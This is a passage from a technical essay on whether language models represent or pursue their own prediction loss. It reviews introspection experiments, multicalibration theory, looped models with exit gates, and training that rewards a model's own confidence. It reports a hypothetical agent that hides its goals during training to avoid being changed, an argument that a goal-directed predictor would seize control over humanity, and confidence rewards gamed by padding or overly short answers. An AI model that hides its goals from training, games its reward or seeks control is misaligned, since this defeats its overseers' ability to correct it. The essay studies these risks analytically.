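This result does not establish that the model has privileged access to its own entropy. The lookup table uses only the quoted token, while the model has access to the whole conversation. A different model given the same conversation could probably estimate the entropy well too, because models tend to agree on which texts are predictable. Training an outside model on the same labels, as Binder and colleagues did, would show how much of the success depends on access to the model's own state.

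Another part of the experiment did separate the internal state from the text. LFM2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, so each token passes through only a few of the many small networks, or experts, in a layer. After training, the model could often name the top-ranked expert. Some rankings are near ties, and tiny rounding differences between two ways of running the model can change the winner while the text stays the same. In these cases, the model usually named one of the two contenders but did no better than chance at picking the winner. This would be expected if the model recomputed the answer from the context, although a real internal signal might also be too coarse to settle such close calls.

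Geiping also found that most of the internal quantities the model was learning to report changed considerably during training. The model's reports mostly followed the new values, which is good evidence that it was not repeating memorised labels. But Geiping suggests that the changes may also have made the quantities easier to access. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to state its entropy, but not how much of the estimate next-token training had already produced.

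### Loss compared with the chance of being right

Most of the other experiments measure the chance of a right answer, which can differ greatly from the model's expected loss. In an example that Kadavath and colleagues take from the AI researcher Owain Evans, a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100. If it picks any number in that range at random, it will be right about 75% of the time. If each number is a single token, the model's entropy is 4.6 nats, far higher than on ordinary text. A model with a firm false belief has an entropy close to zero but will almost certainly be wrong.

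Predicting correctness also differs from predicting loss in real tasks. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and estimated the entropy of the whole answer. On trivia, low entropy was a useful sign that the model would be right. On programming problems it became less useful as models grew, because larger models solved harder problems and wrote a greater variety of correct programs. A good estimate of correctness would have to ignore that variety, even though it adds to the expected loss.

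P(IK) and the factual probes are therefore evidence about a model's chance of error, though most of their success probably comes from detecting which questions are hard. The small remainder that is specific to the model shows that its activations distinguish some facts it can recall from facts it cannot. That information would help predict the loss on a factual answer, but it isn't an estimate of loss on text in general. Song and colleagues compared models' answers with actual differences in loss and found no privileged access.

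Only Geiping's results involve reports of a model's own entropy and surprisal, and those reports required training. Together with the curves that G. and Lindsey found in unmodified models, they make it plausible that fine-tuning can read out an existing entropy signal. A stricter experiment would keep the original weights while the model reads a text and apply a small trainable add-on only from the start of the question about entropy, so that training could not change the states formed during reading. A second model would read the same text and train on the same labels, and the experiment would compare the two mainly on passages where their entropies differ most. If the first model still reported its own entropy better than the second did, the information must have come from states that next-token training had produced.

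## Whether knowing its own loss helps a predictor lower it

An accurate signal of a network's own uncertainty can lower its loss only if the signal contains information that the output probabilities do not already reflect. Gollakota and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no questions, any signal that forecasts the loss better than the predictor's own entropy reveals a mistake the predictor could correct. Good training should therefore incorporate most of this extra information into the predictions. The main exception is knowledge of which further computation would help, and the strongest argument for loss-seeking relies on this exception.

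### Forecasting a predictor's loss

The theorem concerns a predictor that reads an input $x$ and gives a probability $p(x)$ that the answer $y$ is 1 rather than 0. A loss predictor is a second function that estimates, before the answer is known, how large the first one's loss will be. The baseline is the entropy $H(p)$ of the prediction, which is the loss the predictor should expect if its own probabilities are right. The advantage of a loss predictor is the amount by which its forecasts improve on this baseline:

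$$\text{advantage} = \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{loss} - H(p))^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\text{loss} - \text{forecast})^2\big]$$

Some loss predictors use only the probability $p(x)$. Others also use the input, and the strongest use a representation of the input as well. That representation may come from inside the network that computes $p(x)$ or from another source, such as a second network or a human expert. A probe that forecasts a language model's loss from the model's own activations would belong to this last group.

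The theorem connects loss prediction with multicalibration, which means being calibrated within many subgroups at once. A weather forecaster could be calibrated over the whole year but too confident of rain every summer and not confident enough every winter. To measure multicalibration, one chooses a family of test functions $c$ with values between −1 and 1 and finds the largest value of

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[(y - p)\,c\,]\,\big|$$

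For example, a test function that is 1 for summer days and 0 for all others detects whether the forecasts are too high or too low in summer. Like loss predictors, test functions can depend on the prediction alone, on the input, or on a representation of the input.

### Why a better forecast exposes a mistake

Suppose a predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 in each of a large set of cases. The true rate of "yes" is 0.9 in half of the cases and 0.5 in the other half. The predictor is calibrated, because the answer is "yes" in 70% of cases overall. Its loss is 0.357 nats when the answer is "yes" and 1.204 nats when it is "no".

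| | True rate 0.9 | True rate 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the prediction 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Loss when predicting 0.7 | 0.441 | 0.780 | 0.611 |
| Loss when predicting 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.693 | 0.509 |

The entropy matches the average loss but not the loss on either half. A loss predictor that can tell the halves apart will forecast losses of 0.441 and 0.780, which gives it an advantage of 0.029 over the entropy. But that distinction can also improve the predictions. Changing them to 0.9 and 0.5 cuts the average loss by 0.102 nats.

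This always works because the loss depends on the answer in a simple way. For a yes-or-no question,

$$\text{loss} = H(p) + (y - p)\,H'(p)$$

where $H'(p)$ is the loss if the answer is yes minus the loss if it is no, or −0.847 in the example. The entropy's error as a forecast of the loss is therefore just the prediction's error on the answer, multiplied by a known number. A signal that helps to forecast one of these errors also helps to forecast the other. Gollakota and colleagues show that a loss predictor with advantage $a$ can be turned into a test function that exposes a miscalibration of at least $a/2$. In the other direction, a miscalibration of size $b$, weighted by $H'(p)$, yields a loss predictor with an advantage of at least $b^2$. They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1, so log loss needs some limit on how extreme the probabilities can be.

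Part of the argument extends easily to language models, which assign probabilities to thousands of tokens. The calibration derivation showed that average loss minus average entropy equals the slope of the loss as the logits are scaled up, and this holds within any group of contexts. If a signal picks out contexts where the average loss exceeds the average entropy, shrinking the logits there will lower the loss. In the example, multiplying the logits by 2.6 in one half changes the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, and multiplying them by 0 in the other half changes it to 0.5. An entropy neuron could make this adjustment if a signal in a lower layer distinguished the two halves.

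However, a predictor's loss can be perfectly predictable even when its predictions are poor. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.5 to every case in a group where half the cases have a true rate of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Its loss is 0.693 nats whatever the outcome. This equals the entropy of its prediction, so no loss predictor can estimate the loss better than the entropy does. Yet predicting 0.9 for the first half and 0.1 for the second would cut the average loss to 0.325 nats. Gollakota and colleagues call this a blind spot. A predictor can always be improved if some loss predictor beats the entropy, but it may also be improvable when none does.

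They tested the connection on two public datasets of customer records, one on credit default and one on bank marketing. They trained six kinds of predictor, from naive Bayes to small neural networks, and four kinds of loss predictor, which forecast the squared error from the input and the prediction. They also measured the predictors' calibration in 13 subgroups of one dataset and 15 of the other, defined by features such as occupation, education and gender. The worse a predictor's calibration in its worst subgroup, the larger the loss predictors' advantage. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated overall, the advantage was negligible even within subgroups.

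These results fit the theorem, but they come from much simpler problems than predicting text. The loss predictors also had no access to the networks' internal activations, and predictors with that access are the ones that matter most for language models.

### Whether training uses up the surplus

Some networks have two outputs, one for the prediction and another for its expected loss. The theorem implies that either the second output estimates the loss little better than the prediction's entropy does, or the first output has correctable mistakes. Gollakota and colleagues expect the second output of a well-trained network to do little better than the entropy. It may still be useful during training, because it can show where the predictions are going wrong.

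The same could happen inside a language model without a second output. As with the entropy neurons, training can connect a signal of excess loss to the components that set the model's confidence, until the entropy reflects all the information in the signal. A probe for knowledge of the loss beyond what the entropy provides would then find none, even though the model still uses the signal. Ablating the signal could reveal its role by bringing the excess loss back, much as holding the entropy neurons fixed in GPT-2 Medium appeared to raise the loss very slightly.

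Some theoretical support for expecting this comes from *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023). The paper proves that if a small network with $k$ neurons can find a subgroup where the best possible network with $n$ neurons is badly miscalibrated, attaching the small network to the large one would correct the mistake and lower the loss by more than $\alpha$. But the lowest achievable loss at each size lies between 0 and 1 and never rises with size, so it can drop by $\alpha$ only a limited number of times. There are therefore at most $(k+2)/\alpha$ sizes at which the best network makes a large mistake that a network of $k$ neurons could detect. With $k = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, there are at most 10,200 such sizes, and at every other size the multicalibration error is at most about 0.1.

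The proof concerns networks with the lowest possible loss, and gradient descent may not find them. Błasiok and colleagues say that their result doesn't cover any particular training method. A transformer also can't use a signal of excess loss that appears too late in its computation. If the signal first appears in the final residual stream, a probe could read it there, but the network couldn't use it.

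Training therefore tends to work into the output any information about the loss that the output doesn't already reflect, but how completely this happens in a real language model is an empirical question. It also makes it harder to find a representation of loss by probing for information that the output entropy lacks, because the better a model uses such a representation, the less of that information a probe can recover.

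### What a small model can tell about a larger one

Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, found that models contain information about their uncertainty that their entropy does not show. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has one correct continuation, so a model that is unsure of it lacks knowledge, which is called epistemic uncertainty. "Vänern is" can continue in many ways, and the uncertainty is called aleatoric because no amount of knowledge would settle which one the writer chose. A model could have the same entropy in both cases.

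No one knows the true probabilities of ordinary text, so the researchers used a larger model's predictions as a stand-in. They ran LLaMA 7B on Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended and kept tokens where its entropy was between 2 and 3 bits (about 1.4 to 2.1 nats). They trained a linear probe on the 7B model's activations to predict whether a larger LLaMA model would be almost certain of the next token or about as unsure as the 7B model. The two groups of tokens were the same size and had the same mix of preceding tokens, so the probe could not rely on simple clues, such as a preceding full stop, which almost anything can follow.

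The scores below give the probe's ability to separate the two groups, where 0.5 is chance. The probes trained only on Wikipedia.

| Small and large model | Test text | Small model's entropy alone | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Wikipedia | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Stack Exchange | – | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | Code | – | 0.79 |
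| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Wikipedia | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | Code | – | 0.67 |

These tests left out tokens where the larger model was only moderately sure. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, the accuracy of the probe for the LLaMA 7B and 65B pair fell from about 85% to 75%, still well above what entropy alone could achieve. The small model's weights were frozen, so training the probe did not add the information to the small model.

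The probes could succeed even if training had absorbed all surplus knowledge about the loss, because they forecast the larger model's entropy, which is different from the small model's loss. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.25 to each of four possible birth years for an obscure painter, and 0.25 to each of four words after "Vänern is". If it is calibrated in both cases, its expected loss is 1.39 nats in both. Knowing that an encyclopedia would have the painter's birth year doesn't help the model choose the right one.

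One could test for any remaining surplus by using the probe to sort new text into the two groups and comparing the small model's average loss with its average entropy in each. A difference would mean that the model's middle layers contain information that it doesn't use. One could also train a probe directly on the difference between loss and entropy. Either test should use the small model's own outputs and ordinary human text, since the theorem concerns loss on the distribution where the predictor is used.

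Distinguishing the two kinds of uncertainty can still help a model predict later tokens. Once an article has given the painter's birth year, the model should expect the same year the next time it comes up. One sentence about a lake, by contrast, is little help in predicting how the next sentence will begin. Ahdritz and colleagues demonstrated this with a small transformer trained on artificial questions whose answers were 0 or 1. The first bit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed or random each time. When a prompt already contained the question and an answer, the model copied that answer if it was fixed and ignored it if it was random.

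LLaMA 7B showed signs of the same behaviour. The test gave it a passage followed by one of its own likely guesses, then repeated the passage and measured the entropy of its prediction. A larger LLaMA model was more likely to be certain where the entropy fell furthest for at least one guess. This method scored 0.71 with the 30B model and 0.68 with the 65B model, compared with 0.56 for the original entropy, but it failed on Pythia. The result suggests that LLaMA relies more on the context when it lacks knowledge, but it does not show that the probe's signal causes this.

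### Why wanting low loss does not improve a single prediction

Suppose a model has already absorbed everything it knows about its loss. It could still, in principle, want that loss to be low. For a single prediction, this desire has nothing to do, because honest probabilities already have the lowest expected loss. They do not have the lowest entropy, however. Suppose the model believes that the chance of a yes is 0.7:

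| Reported probability | Expected loss | Entropy of the report |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.765 | 0.325 |

Reporting 0.9 nearly halves the entropy but raises the expected loss by a quarter. A model that minimised its entropy would therefore become overconfident, and next-token training would counteract this.

Wanting low loss doesn't help a model with later tokens in base training either, because the text is fixed and the model's predictions can't change it. Gradient descent can favour activations that make one prediction slightly less accurate but improve later ones, and this doesn't require the model to want low loss.

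An argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) suggests that training would even tend to remove such a desire. Cohen and Hutter discuss a hypothetical agent, inside a network that imitates people, that secretly has other goals and behaves well during training to avoid being changed. During training, the agent's only useful job is to approve the answer that another part of the network computes. They argue that something constant could do this job equally well, so training should replace the agent with that or put its weights to better use. The same reasoning applies to a component that approves honest probabilities because they minimise the expected loss. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the argument depends on the network's architecture and becomes more complicated when different parts of the computation share weights.

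### Choosing what to compute

A desire for low loss would play a larger role if it could influence how the network forms its beliefs. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the proposal that a superintelligence built only to answer questions would need no goals. He argued that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it would have to plan how to gather information, choose efficient ways of solving problems and select an answer from all the possible ones.

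Cohen and Hutter restate this as an argument about systems that learn to imitate people:

1. Imitating people means predicting what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about where to direct attention and what to think about.
3. These decisions must serve a goal, which is to make an accurate prediction.
4. The best way to achieve most goals is to gain complete control over humanity first, if possible, and use all available resources.
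5. Whatever directs the attention will realise this and do so.

Suppose a predictor has time to check one of two questions, and currently gives a probability of 0.7 to both. On the first, the check would reveal whether the true rate is 0.9 or 0.5 and lower the expected loss by 0.102 nats. On the second, the true rate is 0.7 in every case, so the check would not lower the expected loss. Both predictions have the same entropy and the same expected loss, so the predictor can't use either quantity to choose between the checks. It needs to know how much each check would lower its loss.

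Unlike the surplus in the theorem, this knowledge can't be used to lower the loss just by adjusting the output. Knowing that a check would help doesn't reveal what the check would find, so the best prediction beforehand is still 0.7. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor could therefore benefit from an estimate of its future loss when it has to ration its computation. The distinction that Ahdritz and colleagues found could help make such an estimate, since thinking longer is pointless when nothing could settle the question. But it isn't enough on its own, because the larger model may be certain only because it has memorised a fact that the small one could never work out.

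The third step in Yudkowsky's argument is the weakest, at least for language models. A network can make good decisions about what to compute without representing a goal. Attention heads, for instance, bring in information from earlier tokens that match their queries, and training shaped those queries because they lowered the loss. A network could learn in the same way to run its arithmetic components when the input contains a sum. Yudkowsky anticipates this in part, writing that one can "quibble about terminology" but the optimization pressure must come from somewhere. In a language model, much of it comes from the training program. Loss-seeking would require a component that estimates how much different computations would lower the loss and chooses between them on that basis. Such a component would be most useful in unfamiliar situations, where learned habits work less well, but it would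 also use some computation itself.

Cohen and Hutter reply to the fourth and fifth steps. They argue that an accurate prediction is a very short-term goal, so taking over the world is not an obvious way to achieve it. More importantly, whatever directs the attention must have some model of what its choices do. They compare two such models. In Model N, the choices affect only the computation that produces the current prediction. In Model M, they also affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, the outside world. Model N is simpler and fits everything that has happened so far, because computers are built so that a calculation has no noticeable effect on its surroundings before it finishes. Whatever directs the attention should therefore believe Model N and have no reason to look for ways to influence the world.

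Cohen and Hutter argue that Model M adds complexity even if a good predictor of human behaviour already has a detailed model of the Earth, including its computers. A model of the Earth describes only what the computer actually does. To compare its options, the director also needs to predict what would happen if it made choices it never makes, and it must connect those choices to one particular computer in its model of the Earth. It is hard to say how much complexity this adds, and a model trained on a lot of text about how language models run might need only a small addition.

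Whichever side is right about that, the reply isn't evidence against loss-seeking inside the computation. The director in Model N has to estimate how accurate the prediction would be after each of its possible choices, so it has to represent the prediction's expected loss. If such a director existed, it would choose computations because it expected them to bring low loss. Cohen and Hutter argue that it would be harmless, but they make this argument only for systems that learn by imitation. They consider systems trained by reinforcement learning to plan over the long term much more dangerous.

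### Models that choose how long to compute

An ordinary transformer passes every token through the same number of layers, so it has little ability to vary how much it computes. The Ouro models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights, can vary this by running each token through the same stack of layers up to four times. After each round, a small component called the exit gate takes the residual stream as input and outputs a probability of stopping. The model stops once the cumulative probability of having stopped reaches a chosen threshold. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 after the first three rounds, the cumulative probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.88, so the model would stop after two rounds with a threshold of 0.5 and after three with a threshold of 0.8.

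The gate and the rest of the model first trained together. Let $p_t$ be the probability of stopping after round $t$, and $\ell_t$ the loss on the next token if the model stops there. For each token, training minimised

$$\sum_t p_t\,\ell_t - \beta H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is now the entropy of the stopping probabilities and $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours spreading them out. Without this second term, the gate learned always to use the maximum number of rounds. Later rounds usually had a lower loss, so they received more probability and therefore more training, which lowered their loss further. Prediction loss puts no price on computation, and so by itself gives a model no reason to stop early. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026), a paper that examines gates of this kind, explains that the extra term also keeps the gate from favouring any depth before it has learned which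 inputs are difficult.

Under this formula, an ideal gate would learn stopping probabilities proportional to $e^{-L_t/\beta}$, where $L_t$ is the expected loss after round $t$ in a given context. With $\beta = 0.05$, the value used for most of the training, a round with an expected loss 0.05 nats lower than another's would get 2.7 times its probability. The stopping probabilities would therefore reveal how the expected loss differs between rounds. The real gate is a single linear function of the current activations, computed before the later rounds have run. It could come close to the ideal only if those activations predicted how much the later rounds would reduce the loss.

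In a second stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the rest of the model and trained the gate on measured improvements in loss. For each token, they calculated how much the latest round had lowered the loss, $I = \max(0, \ell_{t-1} - \ell_t)$, and converted this to a target probability of continuing:

$$w = \sigma\big(50\,(I - 0.005)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. An improvement of 0.05 nats gives a target of 0.90, and no improvement gives 0.44. The gate must estimate this target before the next token is known, so it has to learn which activations tend to come with an improvement.

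The gate's target is closer to the chance that the latest round helped than to the expected improvement from another round. It describes the round that has just finished, which the gate uses as a guide to the next one, and its formula counts any worsening as zero. Suppose a round is equally likely to raise or lower the loss by 0.2 nats. The average improvement is zero, but the average target is 0.72, so the gate learns to continue.

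Zhu and colleagues compared the gates on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The results for the smaller model were:

| How the model decides when to stop | Average rounds | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always after 1 round | 1 | 41.2% |
| Always after 2 rounds | 2 | 60.4% |
| Always after 3 rounds | 3 | 66.7% |
| Always after 4 rounds | 4 | 67.5% |
| Gate after joint training | 2.5 | About 64% |
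| Gate after training on loss improvement | 2.5 | 66% |

The paper concludes that even the jointly trained gate substantially outperforms a fixed number of rounds. But choosing between two and three rounds by coin toss would also average 2.5 rounds, and would score about 63.6%. At that average, the jointly trained gate was hardly better than chance at deciding which questions needed more computation. The gate trained on loss improvement did clearly better. Because the rest of the model was frozen, this gate must have been using information already in the activations.

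That information may be fairly crude. A simple rule that halted computation once the residual stream was barely changing came within one or two percentage points of the better gate. The information could therefore be mostly about whether the computation has settled, which usually means that further rounds won't help. The result also doesn't show that next-token training creates this information by itself, since the activations had already developed alongside a gate.

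In these tests, the gate mainly saved computation, and accuracy was still highest with all four rounds. An estimate of improvement could also raise accuracy where extra rounds reduce it. When Zhu and colleagues ran the smaller base model for eight rounds, twice as many as in most of its training, its MMLU score fell from 67.5% to 64.5%. After further training on worked solutions, the larger model scored 70.3% with three rounds and 64.7% with four on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

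The Ouro gate is the closest of these examples to a component that chooses computations because they should lower the loss, but the developers built it in and chose what it estimates. It decides only whether to run another round, as in Cohen and Hutter's Model N. One could test whether it really estimates improvement by using text on which the activations keep changing although the loss cannot fall, such as long strings of random digits. A gate that estimates improvement should stop early on such text, while one that only detects whether the computation has settled would keep going.

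## Training that rewards a model for its own confidence

In 2025, several research groups trained language models with certainty about their own text as the only reward. When a model samples from its unaltered distribution, its expected surprisal equals its entropy, so rewarding certainty is close to rewarding low loss on whatever the model writes. This training often improves answers to maths problems at first, but if it continues, certainty can keep rising while accuracy collapses.

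### How the training works

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduced a method called Intuitor. For each maths problem, the model writes several candidate solutions, usually seven. The training program then measures how far the model's probabilities at each token were from uniform, meaning equal for every token in the vocabulary. The average over the solution is its self-certainty:

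$$u = -\frac{1}{T\,V}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\ln\big(V\,p_t(v)\big)$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the solution, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. If the vocabulary contained only "tea", "milk" and "wine", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 would give a self-certainty of 0.06. Doubling the logits would raise it to 0.23.

The program subtracts the group's average score from each solution's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then updates the model based on these values, without using the correct answers. The update makes the tokens of above-average solutions more likely and those of below-average solutions less likely, while a penalty limits how far the model moves from its starting point.

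*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same procedure with a different score, the negative of the average entropy. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also tried rewarding the log-probability of the whole solution, which equals the negative of the total loss the solution would have as training text.

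Agarwal and colleagues compared these rewards with a more direct method, which uses entropy as the loss and lowers it by gradient descent on text the model has sampled. The two methods have different effects. Suppose the model writes only one word after "She poured the". The entropy of its prediction is 1.04 nats whichever word it samples, so every word earns the same entropy reward and reinforcement learning changes nothing. The direct method would lower the entropy by raising the probability of "tea".

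Suppose a model is rewarded for low entropy and writes two words. Its entropy before the second word is 0.2 nats if the first was "tea" and 0.9 nats if it was "milk". Reinforcement learning makes "tea" more likely because the text after it is easier to predict. The reward therefore trains the model to steer towards predictable text, which is also how a model that seeks low prediction loss would behave.

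### Early gains and their causes

The table compares accuracy before and after training. The last column gives the result of rewarding correct answers. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the other tests are in mathematics.

| Study | Starting model | Reward | Test | Before | After | With correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | MATH500 | 54.4% | 61.2% | 63.6% |
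| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | LiveCodeBench | 9.3% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Low entropy | MATH500 | 76.2% | 82.3% | – |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Low entropy | AIME 2024 | 11.0% | 27.0% | – |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Low entropy | Average of five tests | 24.9% | 42.9% | 42.1–43.9% |
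| Agarwal and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Low entropy | MATH500 | 40.6% | 41.0% | 52.0% |

Most of these gains are large for a method that isn't given the correct answers, though Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop each run. The gains also come very quickly. Zhao and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model scored 61.8% after ten updates, slightly higher than at the end of training.

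Such fast improvement suggests that the models learned little new mathematics. Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 often answered chat prompts with repetitive nonsense and scored 9% on MATH500. Intuitor raised its score to 53%, largely by getting it to produce proper answers. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three confidence rewards on other Qwen models and also concluded that the early gains came mainly from following instructions better.

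Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same models with a reward only for putting the answer in the right format. The entropy reward did better in 25 of 30 combinations of model and test. However, they trained and tested on the same problems in every test except GSM8K, a set of school math problems. On GSM8K, the entropy reward did better for only three of six models, and by a large margin only for Mistral-7B (49.2% compared with 39.3%). Several of the other models already had close to a perfect score, which left little room for improvement.

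Rewards that have nothing to do with confidence can also help. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 50.2% on five tests before training, 57.7% after training on low entropy, and 52.8% after training on random rewards. Random rewards produced about a third of the gain from low-entropy training, although they made a smaller model much worse in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding high entropy can also improve a model for a while. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang investigates an earlier finding that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved by 27.4% on MATH500 when trained only to increase entropy.

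Another possible explanation is that the models had seen the test problems before and the training helped them recall the answers. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* makes this less likely. It describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained from scratch on text with the test problems removed and still improved after about ten updates on a single unlabelled problem. One problem can teach a model very little mathematics, so the updates must mostly have changed how it used abilities it already had.

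### Why lower entropy can mean higher loss

Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, and "yes" is right in 70% of such cases. Training on confidence then moves the probability to 0.99:

| Probability of "yes" | Entropy | Expected loss | Sampled answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.611 nats | 0.611 nats | 58.0% |
| 0.99 | 0.056 nats | 1.389 nats | 69.6% |

Entropy falls by more than 90%, but the expected loss more than doubles, because the loss is now 4.6 nats in each of the 30% of cases where the answer is "no". The model's answers are nevertheless right more often, because it almost never samples the less likely one. Higher accuracy therefore does not show that the loss has fallen.

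The extra confidence helps only if the model's most probable answer is usually right. If "yes" were right in 30% of cases, the same change would lower accuracy from 42% to 30% and raise the expected loss from 0.95 to 3.23 nats.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that all rewards of this kind sharpen preferences the model already has. They work this out most fully for a reward that goes to whichever answer is most common among the model's samples. Let $p$ be the total probability of that answer and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty for changing the model. If training converged fully on one round's reward, the new probability would satisfy

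$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\beta = 1$, the probability of an answer that starts at 0.4 rises to 0.64, 0.83 and 0.93 over three rounds, whether or not the answer is correct. Actual updates move the probability in the same direction, but less far.

To see whether real models behave like this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, rewarding it for the probability of its own solution. In 22 cases, the model became more confident but its preferred answer stayed right or stayed wrong. In the other three, the answer went from wrong to right twice and from right to wrong once. In another experiment, they trained the model on six problems where its highest-scoring solutions were mostly wrong. It still learned to solve two problems it had not trained on, so rewarding confidence on one problem can help with another even while it reinforces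 a mistake on the first.

### Collapse and overconfidence

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) continued Intuitor training on Qwen3-1.7B. Between steps 30 and 80, the model's self-certainty score rose from 55.03 to 61.54 and its entropy fell from 0.096 to 0.028 nats. Its accuracy on MATH problems fell from 73.4% to zero.

Those figures come from one run, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments. Accuracy generally began to fall after about 20 updates and sometimes ended below its starting level. The model also used "but" and "wait" less often. These words often introduce a second look at an argument, and the model tends to be uncertain where they occur, so a reward for certainty discourages them.

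He and colleagues adjusted the training settings of five different rewards, and nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps. How the outputs went wrong depended on the formula:

- **Multiplying the token probabilities** favours short answers. At 0.9 per token, ten tokens have a joint probability of 0.35 and a hundred have 0.00003. The model's answers became too brief.
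- **Averaging over tokens**, as both entropy-based rewards did in practice, favours padding. Each repetition of an easily predicted phrase improves the average, and the model began to repeat itself.
- **Self-certainty and majority voting** degraded more slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

Confidence is a useful reward only while it indicates which answers are right. How long that lasted depended largely on the starting model when He and colleagues trained seven models on majority voting with deliberately aggressive settings. The share of rewards that agreed with the correct answers fell below 1% after 14 to 195 steps, depending on the model. The models that lasted longest also gained most from ordinary reinforcement learning with correct answers. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' results, where Llama gained little from a reward that helped Qwen.

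Whether training collapsed also depended on the amount of data. Training on 32 or 128 problems was stable for 600 steps, but training on 512 or more led to collapse. He and colleagues suggest that a model can become certain about a few dozen problems through small, local changes, but that becoming certain about thousands changes how it responds to everything.

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent collapse with a stricter reward. They rank each solution's tokens by certainty and average the certainty within ten windows of 100 tokens, spaced evenly from the most certain tokens to the least. A solution earns a reward only if it beats at least three-quarters of the other solutions, beating each one in at least eight of the ten windows. The final Qwen3-1.7B model averaged 45.3% on twelve tests, compared with 39.2% before training and 43.5% for the best version trained with Intuitor. Its score had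 still dropped from a peak of 46.6%, so the stricter reward slowed the decline but did not stop it.

Training on correct answers also makes models overconfident. According to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), the updates that improve accuracy in this training conflict with those that would improve calibration.

### A direction that reasoning training reuses

The argument against loss-seeking assumes that training mostly builds on representations a network already has. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (Ward, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example in its study of backtracking, where a model interrupts its reasoning with a word like "Wait" and tries another approach. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model made by further training Llama-3.1-8B, backtracks, but the base model does not.

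The researchers had the reasoning model work through 300 problems and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences where it backtracked. They then ran the base model on the same text and recorded its activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They subtracted the average activation over all the text to get a steering direction.

Adding this direction to the reasoning model's activations made it backtrack much more often. A direction computed from the reasoning model's own activations worked about equally well, and the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither made the base model backtrack. The base model's direction did not directly raise the logits of words like "wait", so it seems to represent something more abstract that only the reasoning model has learned to use.

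This supports the part of Turner's claim that he kept after his 2022 correction, that training can extend an existing representation more easily than it can create a new one. It doesn't show that training can use only what already exists, because the connection from the direction to backtracking was new. The direction is also only part of the mechanism, since it was active in much of the text, including places where the model did not backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it.

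Nobody knows what the direction represents in the base model. A natural guess is that it signals that something has gone wrong, and adding random noise to the activations also increased backtracking, which fits this guess. But Ward and colleagues did not compare the direction with entropy or surprisal. A simple first test would be to measure its overlap with the surprisal curve of G. and Lindsey. If they overlap, reasoning training would have taught the model to use a record of its past loss to decide when to backtrack, which is one step closer to acting on an estimate of loss.

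### Pursuing confidence or becoming confident

A model rewarded for its own confidence might learn to make sharper predictions and pick up habits that tend to accompany certainty. Or it might learn to estimate how certain it will be after each possible continuation and choose what to write on that basis. Both models could earn the same reward, but only the second would be pursuing confidence.

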